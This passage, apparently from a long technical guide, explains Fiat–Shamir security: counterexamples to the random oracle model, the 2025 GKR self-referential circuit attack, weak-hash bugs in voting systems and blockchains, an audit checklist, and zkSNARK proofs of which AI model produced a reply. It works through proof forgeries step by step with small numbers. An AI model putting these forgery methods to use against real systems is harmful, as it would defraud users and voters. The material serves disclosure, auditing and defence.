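With a random table, the output of any program the attacker sends matches the table's entry for m with probability 1/2^256. But if H is a real hash function, the attacker can send the code of H as the message m. Run on its own code, that program outputs H(m), and the signer reveals the key.

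The signer would have to run unknown programs, and no fixed time limit is long enough for every possible hash function. In the final version, the attacker therefore attaches a short proof of the program's result, which the signer can check quickly.

Canetti and colleagues admit that their scheme is unnatural, but it fails even if the hash function has no weakness. Many cryptographers had believed that a security proof in the random oracle model at least rules out flaws in a scheme's structure, so that any attack would have to exploit a weakness in the particular hash function.

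In 2001 Barak published a protocol with a similar loophole. The prover commits to a program, the verifier sends a long random challenge, and the prover shows that either the statement is true or the program outputs the challenge. In a live session the program doesn't help a cheating prover, because the prover must commit to it before the verifier draws the challenge. If a hash function supplies the challenge instead, a cheating prover can commit to the hash function's code and then prove any statement, even a false one.

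Two years later Goldwasser and Kalai, in *On the (In)security of the Fiat-Shamir Paradigm*, found the same problem in three-message identification schemes, the kind that Fiat and Shamir had turned into signatures. They constructed schemes that are secure when run interactively but whose signatures can be forged whichever hash function is used.

Both of these protocols are arguments, so a single hash function might still be safe for every three-message protocol that is a proof in the strict sense. But Bitansky, Dachman-Soled and colleagues show in *Why “Fiat-Shamir for Proofs” Lacks a Proof?* that the usual kind of security proof, which runs the attacker's program without looking inside it, can't prove this from the standard assumptions of cryptography.

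### Correlation intractability

Since no hash function can replace a random table everywhere, cryptographers asked which property of the table the Fiat–Shamir transform needs. In 1998, Canetti and colleagues proposed a candidate called *correlation intractability*. They call a relation between inputs and outputs *evasive* if nobody using a random table can feasibly find an input that stands in that relation to its output. For example, "the output is all zeros" is evasive, but "the output starts with a zero" is not, because it holds for half of all inputs. A hash function is correlation intractable if, for every evasive relation, finding an input that stands in that relation to its hash is infeasible even for someone who has the function's code.

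The definition concerns families of functions, in which a public random key s selects the function f_s. Canetti and colleagues proved that no family satisfies it. Their relation contains only the pairs (s, f_s(s)). Each input therefore has at most one matching output, and a random table would almost never return it. But since the key is public, anyone can evaluate f_s on s and get a matching pair.

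The transform doesn't need protection against every relation. In sumcheck, a cheat who claims that the sum is 17 sends a false line pX + q. Its lucky challenge is the point where it meets the true line 4X + 6, which is X = (6 − q)/(p − 4). For 47X + 82, the lucky challenge is 5. The first round is safe if nobody can find a false line that hashes to its lucky challenge. In this relation, each input has at most one bad output, and a program can calculate it.

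The 2019 work by Canetti, Chen and colleagues that introduced round-by-round soundness also showed that protection against relations of this kind is enough for some important zero-knowledge protocols. These protocols use one-bit challenges, run many times in parallel, and can prove any statement that has a short written proof. If the statement is false, the prover can answer at most one of the two challenges in each run, so at most one combination of challenge bits lets a cheating prover succeed. A suitable commitment scheme has a secret key that reveals this combination. Nobody needs to hold the key in practice, but the security proof relies on its existence.

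To build the hash function, Canetti, Chen and colleagues needed unusually strong assumptions. One was that a type of encryption that allows computing on encrypted data stays secure even when it encrypts its own key. *Noninteractive Zero Knowledge for NP from (Plain) Learning With Errors* (Peikert and Shiehian, 2019) needs only the standard assumption that the *learning with errors* problem (LWE) is hard. The problem is to find secret numbers from many linear equations that are each slightly wrong. Modulo 97, one of them might be 12a + 45b ≈ 30. School algebra would solve the equations if they were exact, but with small random errors and hundreds of unknowns, nobody knows an efficient method, even for a quantum computer.

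The key of Peikert and Shiehian's hash function contains a commitment to a program, and anyone can run the program without opening the commitment. To hash an input, a user runs the hidden program on it and writes the resulting commitment as a string of bits. In real use the hidden program is a dummy. The security proof replaces it with one that computes lucky challenges, and a cheat can't notice the change. If the cheat then found a first message that hashes to that message's lucky challenge, the resulting commitment would match the value hidden inside it, which would reveal a solution to a lattice problem believed to be hard.

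The quantum algorithm that Anthropic published in November 2026 attacks structured variants of LWE, but CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) reports no better attack on the unstructured lattices behind plain LWE.

A hash function with a security proof also affects live sessions. In *Fiat-Shamir via List-Recoverable Codes*, Holmgren, Lombardi and Rothblum (2021) proved that if LWE is hard, Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson's zero-knowledge protocol for three-colouring a network is no longer zero-knowledge when copies of it run in parallel. No simulator, even one that exploits the verifier's code, then works against every verifier. Rotem's results for Schnorr's protocol do not rule out simulators that exploit the verifier's code.

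These theorems don't cover most systems in use. In Schnorr's protocol, every challenge has an answer because the statement is true, so there is no lucky challenge for the hash to avoid. Most zkSNARKs are arguments, and a commitment that an all-powerful prover could open in several ways doesn't determine which challenges are lucky. The new hash function is also inefficient, because its key grows with the size of the program that calculates lucky challenges.

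In practice, engineers use an ordinary hash function. *Does Fiat-Shamir Require a Cryptographic Hash Function?*, by Chen, Lombardi and colleagues, describes the belief that engineers rely on, which is that a protocol secure with a random table should also be secure with a sufficiently unstructured function such as SHA-2. The counterexamples show that this can't be true of every protocol, but until 2025 all the known exceptions were protocols that researchers had designed to fail.

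### The GKR protocol

Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies* (2025) reports that in October 2024 the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, was planning a bounty for anyone who broke a hashed proof protocol of their choice that used the Poseidon hash function. Ron Rothblum, whom the foundation had asked to review a draft, warned that the wording was too loose because contrived protocols fail with any hash function. He, Dmitry Khovratovich and Lev Soukhanov then looked for a realistic protocol that fails, and found one based on GKR.

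The GKR protocol, named after Goldwasser, Kalai and Guy Rothblum, proves that the result of a long calculation is correct. The calculation must be written as a circuit, a series of layers that each add and multiply numbers from the layer before. The protocol works backwards from the output, with one sumcheck per layer.

Suppose a circuit modulo 97 has two outputs, and the prover claims that they are 3 and 8. The verifier computes the line 5X + 3, which equals 3 at X = 0 and 8 at X = 1, and picks a random challenge, say 10. The prover now has to show that the line through the true outputs equals 53 at X = 10. The true line's value there is a sum over the numbers in the previous layer, so a sumcheck turns the claim into one about that layer. This repeats layer by layer until the claim is about the circuit's inputs. The verifier checks public inputs itself, and the prover opens its commitment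 to a secret witness at a single point.

In a live session, the verifier is very unlikely to accept a false claim about a circuit's outputs. Under a bound in *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core*, the chance is at most about 1/2^112 for a circuit with twenty layers of about a million numbers each and challenges drawn from about 2^124 possible values.

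The protocol's designers did not propose replacing the verifier with a hash. The blog post *How to prove false statements? (Part 3)* notes that they hinted this could be a problem but did not demonstrate one.

### A circuit that computes its own challenge

Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025), in *How to Prove False Statements*, demonstrated the problem for a GKR-based argument with a committed witness. If a circuit has two outputs γ and γ − 1, the line through them is γ − X, which equals zero at X = γ. A prover's false claim that both outputs are zero therefore goes undetected if the first challenge is γ. A live verifier would almost never pick γ, but a circuit can include the hash function and compute the challenge itself.

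The obvious way to cheat is to calculate the challenge and write it into the circuit. This fails because changing the circuit also changes the challenge. The attack avoids the problem by giving the circuit its own digest (a short hash that identifies it) as the witness. With small numbers modulo 97, it works like this:

1. The cheat designs a circuit that takes a number w as its witness, calculates the commitment to w, and hashes w, the claimed output (0, 0) and the commitment together. The result is γ, and the circuit outputs γ and γ − 1.
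2. The cheat works out the digest of the finished circuit, say 25, and uses it as the witness. Suppose the commitment to 25 is 60.
3. The cheat claims that the circuit outputs (0, 0). This is false for every witness, because the two outputs always differ by one.
4. A reader computes the first challenge by hashing the circuit's digest 25, the claimed output (0, 0) and the commitment 60. Suppose the hash is 31. The circuit hashed the same three values, so its true outputs are 31 and 30.
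5. The line through the true outputs is 31 − X, which is zero at the challenge 31. The line through the claimed outputs is zero everywhere. The two agree at the challenge, so from here on the cheat has a true claim to defend and can follow the protocol honestly.

The reader always accepts, and the cheating prover needs no grinding. The attack works with any hash function because the circuit contains whichever one the system uses.

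A false statement about such a strange circuit is of little use to a thief, but Khovratovich and colleagues also showed how to hide the trick in a useful program. Suppose a program's true output is 40 and the cheat wants to prove 90. The cheat adds a last step that computes

(a − b)·(c − d) + d

from the four numbers a = γ, b = γ − 1, c = 40 and d = 90. Since a − b is always 1, the result is 40, and the altered program gives the right output for every input. In the proof, the cheat pretends that a and b were both zero. The last step would then give 90. The program calculates γ so that it equals a later challenge, and at that challenge the false values of a and b agree with the true ones.

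Testing the altered program can't reveal the trick, because the program never gives a wrong answer. Quanta Magazine gives the example of a program that grades homework. The altered version gives the same grades as the original, but a student with wrong answers can use it to prove that those answers were correct.

### When the cheat cannot choose the circuit

In both versions, the cheat designs the circuit after seeing the hash function. An institution could try to prevent this by choosing a fixed circuit that doesn't contain the hash. Khovratovich and colleagues show that this isn't always enough, because some circuits can run other programs.

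The first example is a circuit that runs any program it receives as a witness, up to a time limit, and turns the result γ into the outputs γ and γ − 1. Its designer doesn't need to know anything about the hash function. The cheating prover supplies a program that reproduces its own code and uses that code to calculate the challenge. The attack then works as before, but the circuit must be impractically deep.

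A more efficient version of the attack uses a circuit that evaluates smaller circuits supplied as part of the witness. It requires a scheme in which the commitment to the whole witness is the sum of the commitments to its parts. Several common schemes have this property. The commitment to the smaller circuit then serves as the digest. Systems that commit with hashes avoid this version unless they commit to different parts of the witness separately, as many do.

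This could matter for proofs about AI models. If the weights are a secret witness, the prover chooses them, and a large network can compute many different functions depending on its weights. An institution that fixes only the network's structure therefore hasn't fully fixed the program. An attack would still need weights that make the network compute the hash function and produce outputs of the right form, which may be impossible in a real model.

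### Defences against the attack

The attack doesn't reveal a weakness in any hash function, and it doesn't threaten ordinary signatures, which prove one fixed kind of statement. It also depends on the GKR prover not having to commit to the intermediate results of the calculation, which is unusual. If the protocol required those commitments, a cheating prover would have to commit to γ before computing the hash that determines γ. Khovratovich and colleagues know of no attack on protocols that require such commitments, but they warn that this doesn't prove those protocols secure.

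One defence is to accept only circuits with too few layers to compute the hash function. Designers can allow deeper, more useful circuits by choosing a hash function that needs more layers, for example by applying a hash many times in a row. They can also split a deep circuit into shallow parts and make the prover commit to the numbers passed between them.

Polyhedra, which sells a GKR-based system called Expander, quickly released a patch based on a change the researchers had suggested. A month later, Arnon and Yogev (2025) proposed another change to the transform in *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation*. Quanta Magazine describes both changes as requiring the program to be simpler than the hash function.

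That requirement is a problem for systems that prove the validity of other proofs, for example to combine thousands of proofs into one. The outer circuit must compute the inner proof's hash function to check that proof. If both proofs use the same function, a limit that keeps the function out of the circuit can't work. The random oracle model doesn't help either, because a random table has no code to put into a circuit.

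As an extra defence, an institution can write the program itself, or compile it from source code it has read, instead of accepting a finished circuit from the prover. It should do this before the prover can influence the design, and pay particular attention to any part that computes a hash or runs code supplied as data.

### How serious researchers think the attack is

Schneier (2025), in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, calls the result exciting in theory but expects no practical attacks from it. He considers the setting highly contrived, though less so than in earlier work. Thaler told Quanta Magazine that in the near term he worries more about coding errors, since people are unlikely to choose a program with the trap when a more efficient one is available. He still wants researchers to find out how dangerous the attack is.

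Canetti takes the attack more seriously. Programmers often adapt code to different systems, and complex code is hard to audit, so an attacker might slip the trap in unnoticed. Yogev believes that someone could easily use the attack to steal money.

They disagree mainly about whether anyone would accept a program with the trap in it. Thaler's argument is strongest when the people who choose the program want it to run fast and can read it. It is weaker when the prover supplies a large compiled circuit and the verifier only tests its outputs, because those tests will always pass. An institution in that position should take Canetti's concern seriously, even though none of these accounts describes such a theft.

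### Standard hashes and hashes for cheap proving

An engineer usually chooses between a standard function, such as SHA-256 or SHA-3, and one designed for use inside proofs, such as Poseidon2. According to *zkComposer*, systems that prove machine-learning computations typically use a standard function such as SHA-3. *VRMaaS* uses Poseidon2.

Standard hash functions are fast on ordinary computers but slow to prove. SHA-256 works on individual bits, while most proof systems work with large numbers modulo a prime. To prove an XOR of two bits a and b, a circuit calculates a + b − 2ab, which takes one multiplication. An XOR of two 32-bit numbers takes 32 multiplications, plus the work of splitting the numbers into bits, and SHA-256 repeats operations of this kind over 64 rounds. Poseidon2 instead adds, multiplies and takes small powers modulo the prime that the proof system already uses, and a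 cube takes only two multiplications.

This advantage matters most when one proof has to check another. If readers check the proof directly, they compute its hashes on an ordinary computer, so nobody has to prove that SHA-3 was computed correctly. An engineer can then choose the standard function, which cryptanalysts have studied for longer.

Standard hash functions can also be practical to compute inside a proof. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a proof that a secret quantum circuit works and stays within stated size limits. The program whose execution is proved computes the circuit's SHA-256 hash, which ties the proof to one specific circuit. It then uses SHAKE256, a relative of SHA-3, to derive 9,024 test inputs from the circuit's code, and simulates the circuit on each.

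Poseidon2's simple arithmetic also gives attackers equations to work with. The Ethereum Foundation planned a bounty to test how secure hashed proofs are with a function of this family. A function that takes few layers to compute is easier to fit into the circuit that the 2025 attack needs, so the simplicity that makes Poseidon2 efficient to prove makes it harder to block the attack by limiting circuit depth.

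Security also depends on how a designer uses the function. Poseidon2 is built around a permutation, a scrambling step that anyone can run backwards. The system in *Soundness of the GKR Protocol* applies this permutation to the data and keeps only part of the result. This saves work, but it lets anyone find a collision, meaning two inputs with the same hash, by picking two full results that agree in the kept part and running both backwards. The paper therefore has to assume separately that nobody can exploit such collisions to swap data in the system's records.

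The draft specification *Fiat-Shamir Transformation* uses a *duplex sponge* to compute challenges. A sponge applies a permutation repeatedly, but part of its internal state is hidden, so users can't directly see or set it. Without that part, an attacker can't simply run the function backwards.

Some systems use Poseidon2 for inner proofs and a standard hash function for the final one. The standard function doesn't make up for a weakness in Poseidon2, because if a cheating prover can forge an inner proof, the final proof will correctly show that the inner verifier accepted it.

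## Making sure the hash covers everything the proof depends on

The security arguments so far rely on the prover hashing the whole statement and every earlier message. Many programs leave something out. A forger can then compute the challenge first and choose the missing value afterwards to make a false proof pass. This usually takes only school algebra, and it doesn't require grinding or any weakness in the hash function.

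*How Not to Prove Yourself* (Bernhard, Pereira and Warinschi, 2012) named two versions of the transform that other researchers had not clearly distinguished. The *weak* Fiat–Shamir transform hashes only the prover's first message, so in Schnorr's protocol the challenge is c = H(a). The *strong* transform also hashes the statement, as in the earlier c = H(g, y, a). A version that hashes only part of the statement is also weak, because a forger can exploit whichever part is missing.

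### Choosing the public key last

Schnorr's protocol with the weak transform shows how the forgery works. The numbers are the same as before (modulus 23, g = 2), but the forger has no key yet:

1. It picks the first message a = 9 and hashes it. Suppose H(9) is 3.
2. It picks any answer, say z = 10.
3. The reader will check that g^z = a·y^c, which is now 2^10 = 9·y^3. The left side is 12, so y^3 must be 9, and the solution is y = 6.

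The forger publishes the key 6 with the proof (9, 10). A reader computes H(9) = 3, finds that both sides of the verification equation equal 12, and concludes that the forger knows the secret exponent for the key 6.

With numbers this small, the forger could look up the exponent of a. In a realistic group, it picks the value a without knowing which power of g it is. It then can't know the secret x behind the finished key, because with x it could compute the exponent of a as r = z − c·x. With the strong transform, the forger must choose a key before it can compute the challenge, and solving for a different key changes the challenge.

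Bernhard and colleagues point out that the weak transform is still safe for ordinary signatures, because the signer's public key exists before the forger starts. It becomes dangerous when the prover can choose part of the statement, such as an encrypted vote, the amount of a payment or the output of a program.

### Two voting systems

Helios is an online voting system with which a Belgian university elected its president and the International Association for Cryptologic Research elected its board. It adds up encrypted votes as described earlier, and officials called trustees hold the key that decrypts the total. For each candidate, the voter attaches an *either-or proof*, which shows that the encrypted vote is 0 or 1 without revealing which.

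An either-or proof combines a real proof of the true option with a backwards forgery of the false one. The prover chooses the challenge for the forgery, but the two challenges must add up to the hash, so the prover can choose only one of them freely and has to prove the other option honestly.

Helios hashed only the first messages of this proof, leaving out the encrypted vote and the election's public key. Bernhard and colleagues showed that dishonest trustees could prepare the first messages of one ballot's proof before the election and hash them. The trustees could then solve a linear equation for a private key under which an encryption of, say, 50 votes would pass as an encryption of 0 or 1. Nobody could distinguish the resulting proof from an honest one. The attack seems to work for only one encrypted vote per election, since a second would require a different key.

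The same omission allowed other attacks. A single dishonest trustee could make the total impossible to decrypt, and no one could tell which trustee was responsible. A voter could also cast a disguised copy of someone else's ballot, which can reveal how that person voted.

The researchers tested their attacks successfully on the live Helios website. They don't believe the vote-adding attack could have changed the outcome of the university's presidential election or the cryptographers' 2010 board election, because both elections limited how many candidates a voter could choose. The attack would be more dangerous in approval voting, where voters may support any number of candidates.

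Seven years later, a voting system that Swiss Post was offering for government elections turned out to have a similar flaw. Lewis, Pereira and Teague (2019), in *How not to prove your election outcome*, found it in the proof that a server had decrypted a vote correctly. An encrypted vote has two parts. The first is a number C, and the second is the vote multiplied by a mask. The mask is C^x, where x is the server's secret key, so the server can calculate it and divide it out. To prove that it used the right mask M, the server shows that the same x links g to its public key y and C to M. It sends two first messages, a and b, and a reader checks two equations:

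g^z = a·y^c and C^z = b·M^c.

The program hashed y, M, a and b, but not C. Take y = 13 and x = 7 as before. A dishonest server picks the false mask M = 8 and the first messages a = 9 and b = 2. If the hash is 3, the answer z = 4 satisfies the first equation, as in the first Schnorr session. The second equation becomes C^4 = 2 · 8^3 = 12, which the server satisfies by choosing C = 3. The true mask for C = 3 is 3^7 = 2, but the proof that the mask is 8 passes, and the vote decrypts to the wrong value.

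The server also shuffled and re-encrypted the votes before decrypting them, so it could give a vote the C it needed. To do this and still pass the separate proof of correct shuffling, it had to know the random number that the voter's computer had used for encryption. Every formal check would pass, but the altered votes would almost certainly be nonsense, so officials would see that something was wrong. A corrupt server could use this to cancel votes for a party it disliked.

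A later paper with the same title, by Haines, Lewis and colleagues, describes how a dishonest voting program could exploit a similar gap. Swiss voters receive a sheet of secret codes by post and compare them with the codes the system returns after they vote. The program could submit a nonsense vote and still obtain the codes the voter expected.

Swiss law required the source code of such systems to be open to public study, so the researchers could publish these flaws. Because of these and other errors they reported, Switzerland used no version of the system in its May and October 2019 votes.

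### Money from a false proof

In April 2022 the security firm Trail of Bits announced flaws in seven code bases that implement zero-knowledge proofs. Its *Coordinated disclosure of vulnerabilities affecting Girault, Bulletproofs, and PlonK* reports that each code base computed its challenges from an incomplete hash. Bulletproofs show that a hidden number lies in a given range, and PlonK is a zkSNARK for general computations. Four of the seven maintainers had fixed their code before the announcement, and a fifth, ING Bank, had deleted it. Trail of Bits could not reach the other two.

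A year later, *Weak Fiat-Shamir Attacks on Modern Proof Systems* (Dao, Miller and colleagues, 2023) reported a wider survey of open-source code, which found 36 weak implementations across 12 proof systems. In a talk about the survey, Dao and colleagues said they had examined more than 75 implementations, so nearly half may have had the flaw.

The attack on PlonK relies on the public inputs entering the verifier's main equation only as a weighted sum, with weights that depend on the challenges. If the program doesn't hash the public inputs, a forger can fill in the rest of the proof arbitrarily, compute the challenges, and work out what the sum has to be. The forger can then choose all but one of the public inputs and solve for the last. For example, if two inputs must satisfy 3·v + 5·w = 40 modulo 97 and the forger wants v to be 90, setting w to 51 satisfies the equation.

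A random-looking leftover value doesn't always expose the forgery. Dusk Network, a blockchain that hides payment details, used PlonK to prove that each payment was valid. Each payment included a *nullifier*, a number that marks a coin as spent and normally looks random. Dao and colleagues showed that an attacker could create a coin worth a trillion units of the currency and use the nullifier as the leftover value.

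The researchers reported this four days before Dusk's test network opened in March 2022, and Dusk deployed a fix in April, with no user funds at risk. In 2023, they reported a similar flaw in the Bulletproofs of another blockchain, Incognito Chain, which had been running for more than three years. Attackers could have used it to create money there too. Forged proofs look exactly like honest ones, so nobody can tell from old payments whether anyone exploited either flaw.

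An institution that has accepted proofs from a faulty program has the same problem. Fixing the program protects only against new forgeries, so the institution should also ask for new proofs of any old claims it still relies on.

### Messages missing from a combined check

Hashing the whole statement isn't enough if the program leaves something the prover sends later out of the hash. This omission often happens when a verifier combines several checks to save time.

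Suppose two quantities modulo 97 should both be zero. The verifier can draw a random w and check only that the first plus w times the second is zero. If a cheating prover has already fixed the quantities at 37 and 6, the check passes only for w = 10, since 37 + 6 · 10 = 97. But if the prover learns that w is 10 while it can still change the first quantity, it can keep the second at 6, set the first to 37, and pass the check.

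Solana, a large public blockchain, had an error of this kind in *confidential transfers*, which hide the amount of a payment. Some transfers carry a fee, which is either a percentage of the amount or a fixed maximum. The sender encrypts the fee and proves that it is one or the other. The verifier checked this either-or proof by combining three equations using an additional challenge w. One of the two challenges in the either-or proof comes from the prover, but the program didn't hash it before computing w. zkSecurity's *Uncovering the Phantom Challenge Soundness Bug in Solana's ZK ElGamal Proof Program* explains that a forger could choose that challenge after learning w, so that the errors in the three equations cancelled out.

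An attacker could use this to set any fee, including one that created or destroyed tokens. A security researcher at zkSecurity found the flaw in June 2025, and adding one line of code fixed it. Engineers had already repaired other omissions in the same program after another researcher showed in April that several unhashed values made it possible to forge arbitrary proofs. According to the Solana Foundation's *Post Mortem* of the April flaw, auditors had previously reviewed the program, yet an attacker could have created unlimited tokens or emptied any confidential account.

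After the second report, Solana switched off confidential transfers and then the whole proof program. The Solana Foundation's second *Post Mortem* (2025) says that hardly anyone was using the feature and that there was no known exploit of the flaw.

Ciobotaru, Peter and Velichkov found a similar case in September 2023, while auditing a PlonK verifier for the blockchain Linea before its release. They presented it at the Financial Cryptography conference in 2026, in *The Last Challenge Attack on Fiat-Shamir in KZG-based SNARKs*. The verifier hashed the statement correctly, but it computed the last challenge without hashing the last two messages of the proof. Each of these messages supports a separate check, and the challenge combines the two checks. A forger could choose any public input, fill in the rest of the proof, compute the challenge, and then solve two linear equations for the two missing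 messages.

Only the verifier uses this last challenge, since the prover has nothing left to send. Ciobotaru and colleagues warn that developers may therefore assume it needs less care. The flaw was in gnark, one of the code libraries that Trail of Bits had reported in 2022 for using a weak transform. Its maintainers had fixed that error, and they fixed this one in October 2023.

### Six more proof systems

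In *Unfaithful Claims* (2026), Sheoran and Wik of the security firm OtterSec describe the same kind of error in six more systems. Most of the six prove that a program ran correctly and produced a stated output. To demonstrate the flaw, the researchers forge proofs of a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, though no such counterexample can exist.

One cause is a common way of shortening sumcheck. In the small example, the prover sent the whole first line, 4X + 6. It can save space by sending only the line's value at 0, which is 6. The values at 0 and 1 must add up to the claimed sum of 16, so the reader can work out that the value at 1 is 10.

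When the prover sends the whole line, the hash can safely leave out the claimed sum, because the line determines it. In the shortened version, the same omission allows a forgery. Suppose a forger sends 10 instead of 6, and the hash returns the challenge 5. Modulo 97, the true line and the line 42X + 10 both equal 26 at that point. The second line's values at 0 and 1 are 10 and 52, so the forger claims that the sum is 62 and does the second round honestly. The reader accepts 62, although the true sum is 16.

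In this example, the forger has to accept whatever false sum comes out. The real systems left several values out of the hash, which gave a forger more choice.

| System | What the program did not hash | What the forger has to solve | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jolt | The claimed sums in its sumchecks | A few linear equations | October 2025 |
| Nexus | Totals that must cancel if the program's parts agree | A few linear equations | October 2025 |
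| Cairo-M | The program's output and final state | Equations with fractions | October 2025 |
| Binius64 | The public inputs and outputs | One linear equation in hundreds of bits | December 2025 |
| Expander | The public inputs and the claimed result | Linear equations | January 2026 |
| Ceno | Values that summarize memory reads and writes | A quadratic equation | March 2026 |

Polyhedra patched Expander after the 2025 attack on GKR, but that attack works even when the program hashes everything correctly. In Binius64, a single 128-bit equation had to determine hundreds of bits of public data, so many different inputs and outputs satisfied it, and the same proof could pass verification for all of them.

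### Why programmers keep making this error

Most academic papers describe the interactive protocol and add that the Fiat–Shamir transform can remove the interaction. In a live session, the verifier already knows the statement when it draws a challenge, so the description doesn't need to mention that a hashed challenge must depend on the statement. Programmers have to work out what to hash. The PlonK paper says to hash the "transcript", but Trail of Bits found that several teams had misunderstood the term. The Bulletproofs paper recommended an insecure version, which its authors corrected in 2022 after Trail of Bits contacted them.

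A correct security proof doesn't help if the program implements a different protocol. Lewis and colleagues noticed that the document proving the Swiss system's security described a decryption proof that appeared correct. But the protocol specification described a different one, which the programmers had followed.

The way companies build software makes it easier to leave a value out of the hash. OtterSec observes that different modules handle different parts of a proof, and each programmer may assume that another module hashes a shared value. Hashing also takes time, so teams that compete on speed look for values they can leave out. Some omissions are harmless, like leaving out the sum when the prover sends the whole line, but a later change can make them dangerous.

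Ordinary tests don't reveal the error, because honest proofs still pass. Testers often change random parts of a valid proof to check that the verifier rejects it. Even a flawed program almost always does, because a forger has to solve for the right value, and a random change is very unlikely to produce it.

Software libraries help only partly. Solana's program used Merlin, a library that keeps a running hash of the messages, as zkSecurity notes in an audit report. But according to Dao and colleagues, Merlin cannot detect that a programmer forgot to add something. Their tool, Decree, has the programmer first list all the inputs and challenges in order, and the program reports an error if one is missing. Other libraries automatically hash every value they read from the proof file, but this leaves out public inputs that reach the verifier separately, as they did in Binius64.

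*How to fake zero-knowledge proofs, again* describes a gap in the voting system Belenios. Although Belenios did not use the weak transform, an attacker who controlled the voting server and the decryption trustees could fake a proof in some circumstances.

### How to audit what a program hashes

An auditor can find these errors by comparing the verifier's equations with the inputs to its hash function. The work has five steps.

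**1. The auditor lists every value in the verifier's equations.** The auditor should take the equations from the program, since the paper may give different ones. The list should include the public inputs and outputs, keys, the generator g, the modulus, commitments, claimed sums and any challenges the prover supplies. For a proof about an AI model, it would include the commitment to the weights. It should also include values that reach the verifier outside the proof file.

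**2. The next step is to mark when each value becomes fixed.** Some values, such as g when it comes from a public standard, are the same for everyone. The prover chooses others at the start or in a particular round. If an institution chooses the public inputs before the prover begins, a cheating prover has less freedom but may still choose the claimed output.

**3. Check that the program hashes each value in time.** The rule in *Unfaithful Claims* is that the program must hash a value before it computes any challenge that controls an equation containing that value. For the shortened sumcheck, the result looks like this:

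| Value | When it becomes fixed | Challenge that must depend on it | Hashed in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The polynomial f and the modulus | Before the proof | First | Yes |
| The claimed sum | Before the proof | First | **No** |
| The first line's value at 0 | Round 1 | First | Yes |
| The second line's value at 0 | Round 2 | Second | Yes |

The second challenge needs the same care as the first, even though only the reader uses it. If a developer wants to leave a value out because other hashed values already determine it, the auditor should ask for a written proof. Hashing one more number is usually less work than rechecking that proof after every change to the code.

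**4. Check how the program separates its inputs.** Lewis and colleagues found that the Swiss system joined numbers together without marking where each one ended, so the pair 31 and 7 had the same hash as 3 and 17. They didn't find a way to exploit this, but a forger might be able to replace one statement with another that has the same hash. The program should record the type and length of each value it hashes. It should also start the hash input with a label naming the protocol, its version and the purpose of the proof. Without this label, someone might reuse a proof from one system in another that hashes the same numbers.

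**5. Testing with altered statements.** The tester takes a valid proof, changes one public value at a time, and checks that the first challenge the verifier computes changes every time. Checking only that the verifier rejects the altered proof isn't enough, since a flawed verifier would normally reject it too. The tester should then change each of the prover's messages in the same way and check that the next challenge changes. If a challenge stays the same, the tester should try to solve the verifier's equations for the altered value, because a working forgery is the clearest evidence of a flaw.

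Trail of Bits also recommends *test vectors*, which are published examples of correct inputs and results. A program that hashes the wrong values computes different challenges, so its results don't match the published ones. But most proof systems have no published test vectors, so two teams that want to compare their programs must first agree on exactly what to hash.

These steps check only the hash's inputs. Other errors in a verifier can be just as serious, including the one that later let researchers forge the proof about a secret quantum circuit.

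## Proving which AI model produced an answer

A customer who sends a question to an AI service sees only the reply. Even if the reply is well written, the service may have used a cheaper model than it promised, or an intruder may have altered the text. Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that an outside evaluator who has tested a model can't tell whether the company serves that same model to the public.

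In November 2026, Anthropic and researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare released FlashProve, an open-source prototype for proving which model produced a reply. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) calls this provable inference, where *inference* means running a trained model. The proofs are zkSNARKs, so anyone can check them at any time without seeing the model's weights.

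### From the weights to a public proof

The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion weights. The provider first encodes the weights and publishes a commitment to them. This takes about 39 minutes on one H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, and the commitment covers about 16 million requests.

Proofs of this type usually commit with a *hash tree*. The provider hashes the encoded entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash remains. To open an entry, the provider shows it along with one neighbouring hash from each level, about 30 hashes for a billion entries. The encoding spreads every weight over many entries, so the encodings of two different sets of weights differ in a large share of positions, and a few hundred random openings are enough to expose a swap. The limit of 16 million requests probably exists because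 each proof opens some entries, and too many openings would start to reveal the weights.

The provider sends the reply before proving it. Because the reply is already known, separate hardware can run the prompt and reply through the model in a single pass, which gives the model's scores for the next token at every position. The provider records the matrix multiplications, rounding and other operations in this pass, and proves that they were carried out as specified and with the committed weights.

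Maverick is a *mixture-of-experts* model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. In each mixture-of-experts layer, a router picks one of 128 experts, and one more expert always runs. About 17 billion of the model's 400 billion weights are therefore active per token, and the proving work grows with the number of active weights, not the total. According to *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (孙, 2026), the proof also establishes that the router picked the right expert, without revealing which one.

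### Checking a layer with sumcheck

Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices of weights by lists of numbers. The standard way to check this with sumcheck works as follows for a tiny layer modulo 97. The committed weights are 2 and 3 in the first row, and 4 and 1 in the second. For the inputs 5 and 6, the outputs are

2·5 + 3·6 = 28 and 4·5 + 1·6 = 26.

1. As in the GKR protocol, the verifier takes the line through the two outputs, 28 − 2X. If the first challenge is 10, the line's value there is 8.
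2. The same challenge merges the two rows of weights into one. The line through the first column is 2 + 2X, which equals 22 at the challenge. The line through the second is 3 − 2X, which equals −17, or 80. The provider now has to show that 22·5 + 80·6 is 8, which is true modulo 97.
3. This is a sum over two columns, so one round of sumcheck reduces it to a single point. The line through 22 and 80 is 22 + 58Y, and the line through the inputs is 5 + Y. The provider sends their product, 58Y² + 21Y + 13, whose values at 0 and 1 are 13 and 92. They add up to 105, which is 8.
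4. If the next challenge is 3, the product equals 16. The provider states that the weights contribute 2 at this point and the inputs contribute 8, and 2·8 is indeed 16. It proves the 2 by opening its commitment to the weights. The 8 is a claim about the layer's inputs, which came from the previous layer, so the procedure can continue there.

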